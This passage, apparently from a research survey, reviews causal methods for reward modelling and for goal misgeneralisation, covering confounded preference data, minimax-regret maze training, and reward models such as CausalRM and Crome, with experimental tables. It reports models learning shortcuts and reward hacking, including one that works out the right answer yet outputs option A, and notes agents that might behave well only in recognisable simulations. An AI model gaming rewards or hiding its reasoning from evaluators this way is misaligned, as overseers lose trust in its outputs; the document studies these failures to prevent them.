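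- **Consistency:** the recorded choice is the one that the person would make if shown that prompt and those answers.
- **No unobserved confounding:** the choices people would make are independent of which prompts and answers they happen to see.
- **Positivity:** every combination of a prompt and two answers has some chance of appearing.

Let p be the share of people who would choose answer A over answer B if everyone judged that pair. Positivity ensures that, with enough data, some people do judge it. Because there is no confounding, those people don't differ systematically from everyone else, and consistency means that their recorded choices are the ones that p describes. The observed share therefore equals p. Under the Bradley–Terry model, p = σ(r_A − r_B), so developers can calculate the difference in reward, though not the rewards themselves:

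r_A − r_B = log(p / (1 − p)).

The earlier example of correctness and length violates positivity, because a correct short answer never appeared beside a wrong long one. Even when all three assumptions hold, the data identify how people choose, including any taste for flattery. The standard of value here is the raters' judgement, rather than the given utility function used in the theorems about agents.

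### Features instead of whole texts

Positivity can't realistically hold for whole texts, because almost all possible answers never appear in any dataset. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore replace it with two assumptions about latent features, which are underlying properties such as truthfulness or tone. Latent sufficiency means that the reward depends on the text only through these features. Latent positivity means that every combination of features has some chance of appearing. Under these assumptions, developers can predict people's choice between two new answers from the average choice between old answers with the same features.

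The features must include properties of the prompt. People may want a summary to be more concise than a story, so the value of conciseness depends on the task. Developers could ignore the prompt if it added the same amount to the reward of every answer, because that amount would cancel out when answers are compared. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar think this is rarely the case.

Meeting one of the two assumptions makes the other harder to meet. A longer list of features makes it more plausible that nothing important is missing, but it also multiplies the combinations that must appear in the data. Two yes-or-no features per answer give 16 possible pairs of feature profiles, and ten give more than a million, before counting the features of the prompt. Some combinations are also naturally rare, since complete answers are seldom short. Developers can manage with fewer combinations if they assume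 a simple formula, such as a weighted sum, though the formula may be wrong. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar stress that their conditions are sufficient but not strictly necessary, and that data from several environments might allow weaker ones.

In practice, a reward model also has to learn the features itself, without learning spurious ones. If it leaves out a feature that people care about, its estimates for the other features will be biased. Tien and colleagues' feeding robot had this problem when its reward model could not observe the food.

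### Experts who write and judge their own prompts

On many chat services, the person who writes a prompt also judges the answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that this can violate the assumption of no confounding, and they believe they are the first to address the problem explicitly in preference learning for AI. Their example is a service used by both medical experts and laypeople. Experts ask more specialist questions, which lead to answers full of jargon, and they also like such answers more than laypeople do. Expertise therefore influences both which answers appear in the data and which ones are preferred.

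Suppose, for example, that half of the users are experts, and that for specialist questions 80 per cent of experts and 30 per cent of other users prefer a technical answer to a plain one. If experts write 90 per cent of the specialist questions, the technical answer wins 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 30 = 75 per cent of the recorded comparisons. If the service assigned specialist questions to users at random, the technical answer would win 55 per cent. The technical answer's reward exceeds the plain answer's by 1.10 in the first case and 0.20 in the second, and collecting more data in the first way will not reduce this difference between the cases.

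Whether this does harm depends on who uses the reward model later. The 75 per cent figure predicts choices well as long as experts keep asking most of the specialist questions, but it fails if, say, many patients start asking specialist questions about their own diagnoses.

Assigning prompts at random removes the confounding, but the average of 55 per cent it produces describes neither group. The alternative is to record who is an expert and estimate rewards separately for each group. Positivity must then hold within each group, so some people without medical training have to judge technical answers to specialist questions, because otherwise their preferences about those answers cannot be learned from the data.

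### Experiments with correlated features and differing aims

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar first tested what happens when two features that both matter tend to occur together. They used UltraFeedback, a dataset in which every answer has scores from 0 to 5 for truthfulness and for following instructions. They defined the true reward as one quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction-following score, and used it to decide which answer won. The reward models were trained only on the texts and the winners. Each training set had 15,000 comparisons, chosen so that the difference in truthfulness between the two answers had a particular correlation with the difference in instruction-following. The table gives accuracy on new pairs with the same correlation, and on pairs in which one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

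| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar pairs (%) | Accuracy on conflicting pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3 | 64.5 |
| 0.3 | 68.3 | 62.0 |
| 0.6 | 67.8 | 59.7 |
| 0.9 | 67.6 | 57.8 |

Accuracy on conflicting pairs falls by almost 7 points from the first row to the last, but a developer who checked only similar pairs would see a fall of less than 2. The correlation in UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63, so ordinary data resemble the third row. Neither feature is spurious here, and the models presumably go wrong by giving them the wrong weights. Models can learn which feature counts for more only from conflicting pairs. If the score differences follow a normal distribution, these pairs make up 50 per cent of the data at a correlation of zero but only 14 per cent at 0.9. Some conflicting pairs always remain, so enough data would solve this problem, unlike the one in the example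 of correctness and length.

The second experiment studied confounding by the rater's aim. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, raters judged helpfulness on one set of prompts and harmlessness on another. The two sets differ a great deal because raters testing for harmlessness tried to provoke bad behaviour. Siththaranjan and colleagues had added synthetic judgements so that every pair of answers has a verdict for both aims. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could therefore vary how often the aim matched the type of prompt, from 50 per cent (no confounding) to 100 per cent (the original data).

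The experiment compared three reward models, each given the rater's aim and trained on 30,000 comparisons. The basic model received the aim as an extra input. The two-output model converted the text into a shared set of internal features, then used a separate output for each aim. The adversarial model added a network trained to predict the aim from those features, while training pushed the features to make this prediction hard. The table gives accuracy on mismatched cases, such as judging harmlessness on a prompt from the helpfulness set.

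| Training data with matching aim and prompt (%) | Basic model (%) | Two outputs (%) | Adversarial model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60.0 | 62.9 | 63.7 |
| 80 | 56.7 | 58.6 | 61.3 |
| 90 | 55.9 | 56.3 | 58.9 |
| 100 | 54.9 | 53.8 | 53.5 |

When the training data had no mismatched cases, all three models did little better than chance on such cases, and the adversarial model did worst. The adversarial model scored 68.4 per cent on matched cases, so an ordinary held-out test would have ranked it first. When a tenth of the training data were mismatched, its accuracy on mismatched cases rose by 5.4 points, while the basic model gained only 1.0. The causal design made better use of varied data but could not replace them, as one would expect if positivity is the missing condition. The adversarial method also risks hiding information the reward model needs, if the type of prompt does affect which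 answer is better.

These accuracies are modest, and the task was partly synthetic. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also did not train a policy on any of the rewards, a test that Tien and colleagues' reward models failed despite being far more accurate. The experiment gave the models the rater's aim, which a real chat service seldom has. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest inferring it from users' histories or asking people to explain their choices. They also recommend generating pairs of answers that differ in a single feature, so that the data contain the combinations of features that ordinary use leaves out.

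## Tests of training situations chosen to separate the intended goal from its proxies

Just as developers can generate pairs of answers that differ in a single feature, they can change the situations in which an agent trains without changing the learner. Langosco and colleagues did this when they moved the coin in CoinRun. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues ask whether an algorithm could find situations that separate the intended goal from its proxy without anyone knowing what the proxy is.

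The main example is adapted from Langosco and colleagues' cheese maze. The agent, a mouse, may learn "go to the corner" instead of "go to the cheese".

### Mazes that distinguish the two goals

A maze is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. When the cheese is in the corner, the shortest route to one is the shortest route to the other, so training in that maze can never count against a mouse that seeks the corner. A maze is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible return on the intended goal. (The return is the total discounted reward.)

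The definition tests only how well a proxy-seeking mouse would do by the standard of the intended goal, not how well a cheese-seeking mouse would do by the standard of the proxy. The goal-environment ambiguity of Friedl and colleagues is stricter because it tests both.

A maze with the cheese outside the corner usually separates the intended goal from its proxy, but not always. If walls cut the cheese off from the mouse, every policy scores zero, so the maze gives no evidence against the proxy.

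### Average reward and worst-case regret

Ordinary training optimizes a policy's average return over a fixed distribution of mazes. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, a share α of the training mazes distinguishes the intended goal from the proxy, and training may stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α is at most ε, some policy meets this stopping condition and still pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment. If a share β of the deployment mazes is C-distinguishing, that policy's average return there is more than β × C below the best possible.

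Suppose α = 0.001 and ε = 0.01. A mouse that always goes to the corner does as well as possible in 999 mazes out of 1,000. It loses at most 1 in the remaining maze, so its average return is at most 0.001 below the best and it passes easily. It would pass even if 1 maze in 100 distinguished the goals. If the cheese is then outside the corner in nine mazes out of ten, and the mouse never finds it there, its average return drops from 0.999 to 0.1.

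Like Fluri and colleagues' results, the theorem doesn't give the probability of such an outcome.

The alternative is to train by searching for the policy with the lowest worst-case regret. For each policy, an adversary (here, an algorithm that chooses mazes) picks the distribution on which that policy's regret is highest. The second theorem is that any policy within ε of the minimum worst-case regret is also within ε of the best return on every distribution the adversary could have chosen, including the deployment distribution.

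The mouse sees the whole maze, so a single policy can take the best route in every maze. The minimum worst-case regret is therefore zero, and a policy within 0.01 of that minimum has an average regret of at most 0.01 on any mixture of mazes. The corner-seeking mouse fails this test because the adversary can choose only mazes where the cheese is not in the corner and push its regret close to 1.

The argument doesn't depend on what the proxy is, so the theorem excludes every proxy that would lower the mouse's return by more than ε, including those nobody has thought of. Conversely, any policy that stays within ε of the best return on every distribution approximately minimises worst-case regret.

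It matters that the adversary seeks regret and not simply failure. The table shows why, ignoring the small penalty for longer routes.

| Maze | Best possible return | Return of the corner-seeking mouse | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cheese elsewhere | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cheese behind walls | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An adversary that minimises the mouse's return succeeds in both of the last two rows, but once the mouse has learned to find cheese, the adversary can succeed only by walling the cheese off. An adversary that maximises regret gains nothing from an impossible maze, so it has to move the cheese to a place the mouse could reach but doesn't.

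For most training mixtures, the cheese was out of reach in about 80 per cent of the mazes that the return-minimising method stored, compared with about 18 per cent of ordinary mazes with the cheese in the corner. The mice trained with this method never became competent, even in ordinary mazes.

The guarantee weakens if the agent can't see everything that matters. Suppose the cheese is behind one of two identical doors and the mouse can open only one. The lowest worst-case regret any policy can achieve is then 0.5, so a mouse that needlessly loses 0.5 in other mazes could still count as optimal. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, show that learning does stall in this way, because the adversary keeps choosing situations in which regret can't fall any further. They propose a refinement that lets the agent keep learning in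 other situations.

### Adversaries in three grid worlds

No practical algorithm finds the true worst case, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested approximations. All of them used the same kind of network and the same learning algorithm, and differed only in how they chose mazes:

- Domain randomisation, the standard method, draws fresh mazes from a fixed distribution.
- Prioritised level replay estimates the mouse's regret in freshly drawn mazes, keeps a store of 4,096 with high estimates and trains only on those.
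- ACCEL does the same, but also adds copies of stored mazes with a dozen small random edits, such as a new wall or a different starting point for the mouse.

In the main tests, ACCEL's edits never moved the cheese. It could multiply the distinguishing mazes it came across, but it couldn't invent one.

The last two methods need an estimate of regret, and the researchers tried two. The practical estimate is the highest return the mouse has achieved in a maze minus its current average return there. The other uses a graph algorithm to calculate the best possible return exactly, which is feasible only because the worlds are simple.

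There were two tasks besides the corner task. In one, the cheese usually sits on a dish, and reaching either one ends the episode. The other is a version of Langosco and colleagues' keys and chests task. Most of its training mazes have 3 keys and 10 chests, while the distinguishing mazes have 10 keys and 3 chests. The share of distinguishing mazes in the underlying distribution ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

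Mice trained with domain randomisation learned the proxy in the corner and chest tasks until about 10 per cent of the mazes were distinguishing, and in the dish task until about 1 per cent were. They did well in ordinary mazes, and in the distinguishing ones they were good at reaching the corner or the dish, so incompetence doesn't explain these failures. The 2 per cent that was enough in CoinRun would not have been enough in the corner and chest tasks.

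The regret-based methods mostly did better. In the corner task, all of them produced cheese-seeking mice when 1 per cent of the mazes were distinguishing, and some did so at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in every task at every share above zero. The settings listed in the paper imply that, when the share was 1 in 100,000, it drew about 16 distinguishing mazes out of some 1.6 million in the whole corner run, and made the rest of its useful training mazes by editing those.

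Estimating regret takes extra attempts, so these runs took roughly twice as long as domain randomisation. The extra time doesn't explain the difference in results, because in the dish task, 1.5 billion steps of domain randomisation achieved less than most of the regret-based methods did in 200 million.

The researchers had put six copies of the dish's position in the mouse's input, and only one of the cheese's, to make the dish easier to learn. A further experiment varied the number of dish copies, which bears on the objection about inductive bias. With one copy, even domain randomisation was fairly robust. Each increase in the number of copies made mice trained this way more likely to learn to seek the dish, while the regret-based methods performed about as well as before. So in this task at least, choosing the right mazes could overcome a bias towards the proxy.

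### Where the adversary failed

Every method except ACCEL with exact regret stopped working when the share of distinguishing mazes fell below some threshold. With no distinguishing mazes, none of the methods worked in the main tests, because an adversary can't select mazes it never encounters. When the researchers let ACCEL's edits move the cheese, ACCEL filled its store with distinguishing mazes even when the original distribution contained none.

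The researchers also tested trained mice in 122 versions of one maze, each with the cheese in a different place. Some mice that did well on average still didn't go to the cheese when it was in particular positions.

The worst result came from the chest task, where ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than domain randomisation. The practical estimate relies on the mouse having done well by luck at least once. Suppose a maze has three chests, and the mouse has never opened more than one because it spends so much time on keys. If it now opens one on every attempt, the estimated regret is 1 − 1 = 0, although the true regret is about 2. The adversary therefore discards a maze that would have corrected the mouse. ACCEL apparently made this worse by also copying mazes with misleading estimates.

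This is a serious weakness, because few realistic tasks have a formula for the best possible result. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes exact regret as intractable in complex environments and instead favours levels with high "learnability", which the agent solves some of the time. Nobody had tested learnability against goal misgeneralisation when Abdel Sadek and colleagues wrote. It might have the same fault, since a maze where the mouse never reaches the displaced cheese would have a learnability of zero.

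Another option is to train a second agent and use its score as the estimate of the best possible return. PAIRED, the 2020 method that introduced the regret-based approach, does this. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that PAIRED's adversary has an incentive to help the second agent succeed rather than test both agents fairly. A maze could get a high regret score because it suits the second agent, regardless of what it reveals about the first agent's goal. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) is a recent attempt to estimate regret more accurately.

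### Moving the cheese as an intervention

The paper's method has a natural causal interpretation, though the paper does not use causal language. In training, the maze generator sets the cheese's position, which determines both where the mouse should go and when it gets a reward. Because the generator nearly always puts the cheese in the corner, being in the corner predicts reward without causing it. Moving the cheese is an intervention on its position. The rule that rewards the mouse for reaching the cheese does not change, but the correlation between the corner and reward disappears.

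The 122 versions of one maze are counterfactual examples in the same sense as an answer and its shortened copy. The adversary can find them without a causal graph. High regret can mean that the agent's behaviour depends on something that doesn't produce reward, but it can equally mean that the agent is unskilled.

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) built a close analogue with language models. They turned school maths problems into multiple-choice questions and used reinforcement learning to train models to answer them. For one group of models the correct answer was always option A, and for the other its position was random. The questions and options were otherwise identical, and the reward was correct on every example.

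On new questions with the correct answer in random positions, Llama 3.1-8B got 82 per cent right after training with random positions and 31 per cent after training with the correct answer always at A. After the latter training, it chose A 94 per cent of the time. Some models, including the larger Qwen2.5 ones, resisted the shortcut of choosing A regardless of the question. Others could still do the maths but did not use the result. One model correctly worked out that the answer was 2, which was option D, and then answered A.

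The effect of position was clearest on a question about careers, unrelated to maths, that offered a choice between earning money by killing people and doing honest work. After training in which the answer was always at A, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose killing in 84 per cent of 50 samples when it was option A, and never when the researchers swapped the options. Without the swap, one might have concluded that the training had made the model prefer violence.

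### Whether late corrections erase a proxy

The theorems concern only the policy at the end of training, not how training produces it. Mishra and colleagues gave the models that had learned the shortcut another 200 steps of training with random positions. Qwen2.5-3B then recovered almost completely on maths. Qwen2.5-1.5B recovered only in part, and it still picked the killing option in 70 per cent of samples when that was option A. The models from two of its three training runs also still chose A about 84 per cent of the time on general-knowledge questions. Longer retraining might have helped, but a developer who checked only the maths scores could have stopped too soon. This fits Brown and Young's finding that goals from an early stage of training persist through a later one.

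Starting with a good mixture of training situations doesn't fully solve the problem either. Elliott and colleagues saw networks head for the corner first in a simplified version of the mouse's maze. In their main experiments, the cheese's position was random in 60 per cent of episodes, far above the 10 per cent that domain randomisation needed, but the networks still went through a long corner-seeking stage.

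### Whether developers can generate the situations

Everything so far assumes that the adversary can create situations that separate the goals. In a grid world, this means moving the cheese to another square. For agents in richer settings, Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to simulators and to learned models that generate whole environments. They also expect the adversarial approach to improve with AI capabilities, because a more capable adversary should be better at finding rare situations with high regret. *COvolve* (2026) uses language models to generate both the environments and the policies in an adversarial game.

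That is plausible for the search, but less so for estimating regret, which gets harder as tasks get more complex. A simulation may also differ from deployment in ways the agent can recognise. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, deliberately built language models for which training on questions with one label cut accuracy to zero on identical questions with another label. An agent that behaved well only in simulations it could recognise would show the adversary no regret. This wouldn't contradict the theorem, whose guarantee covers only situations the adversary can choose.

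### Whether the reward is right in them

The second assumption is that the reward still favours the intended goal in the distinguishing situations. This is trivial to satisfy when the goal is cheese, because the program that moves the cheese also tracks its location. It is much harder when the reward is itself learned. The theorem holds for whatever reward the developers supply, so if that reward is wrong, it guarantees an agent that is nearly optimal for the wrong reward.

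Suppose developers used the reward model that scores only length, with weights (0, 2), and let an adversary search for prompts with high regret. On a prompt that offers a correct short answer and a wrong long one, an assistant that chose correctly would have high regret under this reward. The adversary would select such prompts, and the assistant would be trained on them until it chose the wrong answer every time. Ordinary sampling might have produced too few of these prompts to affect what the assistant learned.

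An adversary is designed to find unusual situations, and a reward model has probably seen few examples like them. Adversarial training therefore relies most heavily on the reward where it is least trustworthy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest, but haven't tested, treating the goal as uncertain in rare situations and rewarding behaviour that is safe under that uncertainty. They also point to methods that let the agent ask an expert for help when it meets a distinguishing situation that developers couldn't generate in advance.

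## Tests of reward models trained to respond only to causal features

Adversarial training needs a reward that stays correct in unusual situations, so several research groups have tried to repair the reward model itself. They still fit it to people's comparisons but change the training so that its scores depend on causal features rather than spurious ones. One method penalises a spurious feature that developers name, another separates causal from non-causal information inside the network, and a third adds edited answers to the training data.

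### Penalising a named feature

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) assumes a causal graph with a spurious factor Z, such as an answer's length. Z affects the text, the text determines the true reward, and the true reward influences which answer raters choose. Z also affects the choice directly, and this effect represents the raters' bias. An ordinary reward model is trained to predict the choice, so it also learns the bias.

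The goal is a reward model counterfactually invariant to Z, meaning that an answer would get the same score if Z had been different. Training for this directly requires counterfactual examples, which Wang and colleagues consider very hard to write. They therefore require only that scores have the same distribution at every value of Z, which doesn't take counterfactual examples. In their causal graph, every invariant reward model meets this condition, but a model can meet it without being invariant.

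To impose the condition, they sort answers into bins by Z and minimise

average of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) + λ × (sum of MMD over all pairs of bins).

MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how much two distributions differ, including in spread and shape. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. An unconditional version compares all the answers in one bin with all those in another, while a conditional version compares chosen answers only with chosen answers and rejected answers only with rejected answers.

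In each experiment the researchers trained reward models based on Llama-3 8B and then used their scores to train a policy. To test sycophancy, they put "Yes, you are right." in front of the chosen answer in 80 per cent of the training pairs and in front of the rejected answer in the other 20 per cent. They sampled 50 answers to each test prompt. The policy trained on the ordinary reward included the phrase in all 50 answers for 92.7 per cent of prompts. The unconditional penalty lowered this figure to 62.6 per cent and the conditional penalty to 19.8 per cent.

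The way the data was built probably explains why the conditional version did better. Four out of five answers with the phrase were chosen, so they really were better on average, and the unconditional penalty counts against any reward model that reflects this. Among chosen answers, the phrase is unrelated to quality, so the conditional penalty can remove the phrase's influence with little harm. The experiment tests reliance on a stock phrase more than sycophancy, because the users in the training prompts had suggested the correct answer.

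In the test on length, the researchers compared 60 policies trained with the penalty against 56 that used an ordinary reward model with a simple deduction for long answers, and the penalty gave better results. The unconditional version, with 60 demographic groups as the bins, also reduced a measure of discrimination from 0.121 to 0.058 in decisions such as whether to prioritise a patient for a kidney transplant. The researchers also varied the number of bins and the strength of the penalty, but the most informative ablation is the comparison between the two versions of the penalty.

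### When the penalty removes real information

Suppose that 80 per cent of long answers and 40 per cent of short ones are correct. An ideal reward model gives 2 points for correctness and nothing for length, so its average score is 1.6 for long answers and 0.8 for short ones. Changing an answer's length would never change its score, so the model is invariant to length, but the penalty still applies because the two averages differ.

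A model could close that gap by taking 0.8 points off every long answer. A correct answer would then lose 0.8 points when someone padded it, which resembles the overcorrection that Fein and colleagues found in newer reward models. (MMD compares whole distributions, so closing the gap between averages would reduce the MMD penalty but not remove it entirely.) Wang and colleagues' condition follows from invariance only if nothing links length to the rest of the answer's quality, and a confounder such as the writer's care does link them.

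Their own results show that the downside can be large. They altered sets of reviews so that every positive review was linked to one concept, such as food in restaurant reviews, and trained models to judge whether a review was positive. The table shows their results averaged over three concepts in IMDB film reviews. "Bias" is how much mentioning the concept shifts the verdict, in either direction.

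| Reward model | Accuracy without the concept (%) | Accuracy with the concept (%) | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.4 | 73.9 | 18.2 |
| Conditional penalty | 60.6 | 57.6 | 6.2 |
| Unconditional penalty | 87.9 | 88.0 | 11.7 |

The conditional penalty removed the most bias but made the model much worse at the task. But on Yelp's restaurant reviews, it raised accuracy on reviews without the concept from 69.0 to 98.1 per cent. Wang and colleagues leave the reason for the trade-off between bias and task performance to future work. They also used penalty strengths from 0.1 to 3 for different datasets, so a developer would need a trustworthy test of both bias and accuracy to choose a strength.

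A feature can also be spurious for one kind of prompt and causal for another. *SteerRM* (2026) cites work that weights length according to context, which a single length penalty can't do. The same difficulty affects methods that strengthen a good feature. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026), Lu, Yang and colleagues trained a decoder to reconstruct a representation of the prompt from an answer, expecting this to be easier when the answer addresses the prompt. Using the reconstruction error in training raised a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, from 83.2 to 86.8 per cent. But a safe refusal can look off-topic beside a dangerous answer that does what the user asked, so the researchers switch the signal off when it disagrees too strongly with people's choice of answer.

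### Splitting the representation

CausalRM, the method of Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, does not require anyone to name the spurious feature. In its causal graph, a prompt and answer contain causal and non-causal factors, and an ordinary reward model has arrows from both into the reward. CausalRM removes the second arrow by building the network so that only one part of its representation can reach the score:

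1. A language model turns the prompt and answer into a vector, h.
2. An encoder turns h into a causal vector of 128 numbers and a non-causal vector of 512.
3. The reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in the causal vector.
4. An adversarial output tries to predict people's choices from the non-causal vector, while the encoder learns to make it fail.
5. A decoder reconstructs h from both vectors, which discourages the encoder from throwing information away.

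The encoder and the reward output learn by minimising

choice loss + 0.001 × (KL_causal + KL_non-causal) + 0.001 × reconstruction error − 0.05 × adversary's loss.

The choice loss is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The two KL terms grow with the amount of information the vectors carry about h, so penalising them creates a bottleneck that only the more useful information should pass through.

Yang and colleagues trained one set of reward models on maths solutions, starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and another on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogues, starting from Qwen2.5-7B. They then used these reward models to train policies. All figures in the table are percentages, and "other datasets" are ones not used in training.

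| Measure | Ordinary reward model | CausalRM |
|---|---|---|
| Reward accuracy, maths | 67.9 | 70.1 |
| Reward accuracy, maths, other datasets | 83.0 | 85.6 |
| Reward accuracy, dialogue | 70.6 | 72.3 |
| Reward accuracy, dialogue, other datasets | 59.7 | 62.3 |
| Policy's correct answers, maths | 67.8 | 74.0 |
| Policy's correct answers, maths, other datasets | 83.1 | 89.6 |

The policies improved more than the accuracy of the reward models would suggest. On MATH, a set of harder problems, CausalRM was slightly less accurate than the ordinary reward model (58.4 against 60.2 per cent), yet the policy trained on it solved more problems (56.1 against 50.1 per cent). As in Tien and colleagues' experiments, held-out accuracy failed to identify the better reward. However, GoalRM, a rival with no separate non-causal part, reached 72.5 and 88.5 per cent on the last two rows, so most of the improvement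 doesn't depend on the causal design.

In the ablations, removing the adversarial output lowered accuracy on the other maths datasets by 4.1 points, and removing the split into two vectors lowered it by 3.1. When the researchers kept both but removed the KL terms, accuracy fell by 11.0 points to 74.6 per cent, well below the ordinary reward model. The bottleneck that the KL terms impose, which is not a specifically causal idea, therefore seems to matter at least as much as the split.

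### Why spurious information might stay in the causal part

It is unclear why the loss would treat spurious features as "non-causal", since they also predict people's choices in training. The adversarial output removes information that predicts those choices from the non-causal vector, including spurious features, and the choice loss encourages the causal vector to encode them. In the example of correctness and length, the bottleneck might keep only one of the two features, but the loss does not specify which.

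Yang and colleagues prove that the causal factor can be recovered, up to a reversible relabelling, if two conditions hold. The data must come from environments in which the spurious factors vary enough, and the learned causal vector must have the same distribution in all of them. But the training procedure uses one dataset and has no term that compares environments, so it doesn't enforce the second condition. The researchers acknowledge that recovering true causal mechanisms from observed preferences is in general an open problem, and that their method assumes causal and spurious factors can be separated.

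CausalRM still did well when Yang and colleagues planted a spurious feature in the training data. They put "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 80 per cent of chosen answers and 20 per cent of rejected ones, then tested on pairs where the phrase appeared at random. Compared with training on clean data, the ordinary reward model lost 11.4 points of accuracy and CausalRM lost 1.7. A model trained with Wang and colleagues' penalty, which had to use the phrase as its named factor, scored 67.1 per cent on this test, against 70.6 for CausalRM. Yang and colleagues ran the competing method themselves, and the theory doesn't explain why the phrase stayed out of the causal vector, but the result is better than the argument about the loss would suggest.

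They also report that CausalRM's scores for maths solutions hardly varied with length, while the ordinary model and others they tested gave higher scores to shorter solutions. This test compared existing correct solutions of different lengths, so it measured a correlation. They tested the effect of the final answer by intervention, replacing only the boxed result at the end of a solution. Making a correct answer wrong lowered CausalRM's score in 86.1 per cent of cases and the ordinary model's in 65.0 per cent. Making a wrong answer correct raised their scores in 86.6 and 63.7 per cent of cases respectively. This is good evidence that CausalRM responds more reliably to whether the final answer is correct, which removing spurious features alone would not guarantee.

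### Training on edited pairs

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes Crome, a method that changes a reward model's training data but not its network. In Crome's causal graph, the true reward depends only on the question and on the answer's causal attributes, such as accuracy. The answer's other attributes are spurious, though they may be correlated with the causal ones. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash in the main experiments, names five causal attributes for each question and edits answers to make them better or worse in one attribute at a time. Crome uses no list of spurious attributes.

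One training question asks for a table of two potential causes of global warming. The five attributes are accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness. In the answer people preferred, greenhouse gases trap heat in the atmosphere. To make the answer less accurate, the language model wrote instead that the gases make the sky brighter, and it added other errors but kept the table. The original and edited answers form a causal pair, and the reward model learns to score the original higher.

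For a neutral pair, the researchers take two answers to one question and attach both to an unrelated one. The two versions of the global-warming answer might, for example, appear under a question about poaching an egg. Neither is any use there, so the pair gets a tie label, whatever differences in length or style remain. If d is the difference between the two scores, the loss for a tie is

−½ [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)].

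It is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2 points.

These neutral pairs can still permit a strong preference for length among relevant answers. Suppose the reward is relevance × (a × correctness + b × length), where relevance is 0 for an off-topic answer and 1 otherwise. Every off-topic pair is then a tie, however large b is. Srivastava and colleagues accept something like this when they say that the ties teach a model to reward bullet points only if the content is relevant. The causal pairs therefore have to train the model to put more weight on correctness.

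A variant of the method comes closer to changing only spurious attributes. The language model rewrites the worse of two answers, keeping its style but matching its content to the better answer's. The rewritten answer and the better one are then labeled a tie. In the example, people rejected a bare table that didn't explain how the gases cause warming. Adding that explanation to the table and changing nothing else would produce such a pair.

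### Crome's results and ablations

The researchers started with about 60,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback and added only the edited pairs on which an ordinary reward model was wrong or unsure. This made the training set about 3.5 times as large. They compared Crome with an ordinary reward model and with RRM, an earlier method that adds answers to other questions and produces a dataset of similar size. The table gives accuracy for Bradley–Terry reward models built on Gemma-2-9B. reWordBench alters RewardBench's texts in ways meant to preserve their meaning.

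| Test | Ordinary (%) | RRM (%) | Crome (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, held out | 74.6 | 74.8 | 74.0 |
| RewardBench | 79.1 | 83.5 | 85.5 |
| reWordBench | 61.5 | 65.7 | 69.8 |

Crome was slightly less accurate than the other two on data like its training data, but more accurate than both on other data. Its largest gain on RewardBench was in safety, from 69 to 84 per cent, but RRM did better than Crome on the difficult chat questions (69.2 against 65.8 per cent).

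In the ablations, training on causal pairs plus any kind of neutral pair worked better than training on causal pairs alone. Neutral pairs made by attaching answers to unrelated questions gave the best results on RewardBench. Those made by matching the content and keeping the style gave the best results on reWordBench. The reWordBench result fits the argument that ties between off-topic answers can't fully remove a preference among relevant ones.

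Some of the gain may come from Gemini's judgement rather than the causal design, since neither baseline was trained on answers that Gemini had edited. A test with a weaker editor, Gemma-3-27B, gives some idea of how much. In a reward model that reads both answers at once, Crome raised accuracy on reWordBench from 60.0 to 72.7 per cent with Gemini and to 67.9 per cent with Gemma. The method still helped with the weaker editor, but the improvement was over a third smaller.

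Srivastava and colleagues also prove, for an idealised case, that the number of possible spurious attributes hardly affects how much edited data the method needs. The proof assumes perfect edits that never alter a spurious attribute. Real edits do alter them, which is the paper's reason for needing neutral pairs, and they can also alter other causal attributes. In the global-warming example, an edit meant to reduce only clarity passed the automatic check even though it also made the answer less complete by deleting the explanation that gases trap heat.

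### What developers must specify in advance

The methods make different demands, and each can miss a different kind of error.

| Method | What developers supply | What they could overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on a named factor | The spurious factor and its value for each answer | Any spurious feature that nobody named |
| CausalRM | An assumption that causal and spurious factors can be separated | A spurious feature that enters the causal vector because it predicts choices |
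| Crome | A language model that can list and edit causal attributes | An attribute missing from the list, or a spurious one on it |

The global-warming example shows how hard it is to list causal attributes. Crome's editor counted format as causal, with a weight of 0.15, although the paper gives formatting as a standard example of a spurious attribute. The editor was right in this case because the user had asked for a table. Lists that vary with the question can handle such exceptions, which a general rule against rewarding formatting can't. But they also pass the language model's biases on to the reward model. If the language model listed a confident tone as causal, Crome would train the reward model to favor confident answers.

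Many methods still require researchers to name the spurious features in advance. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes one such method, which finds neurons that correlate strongly with five named features and replaces their activity with median values, without further training.

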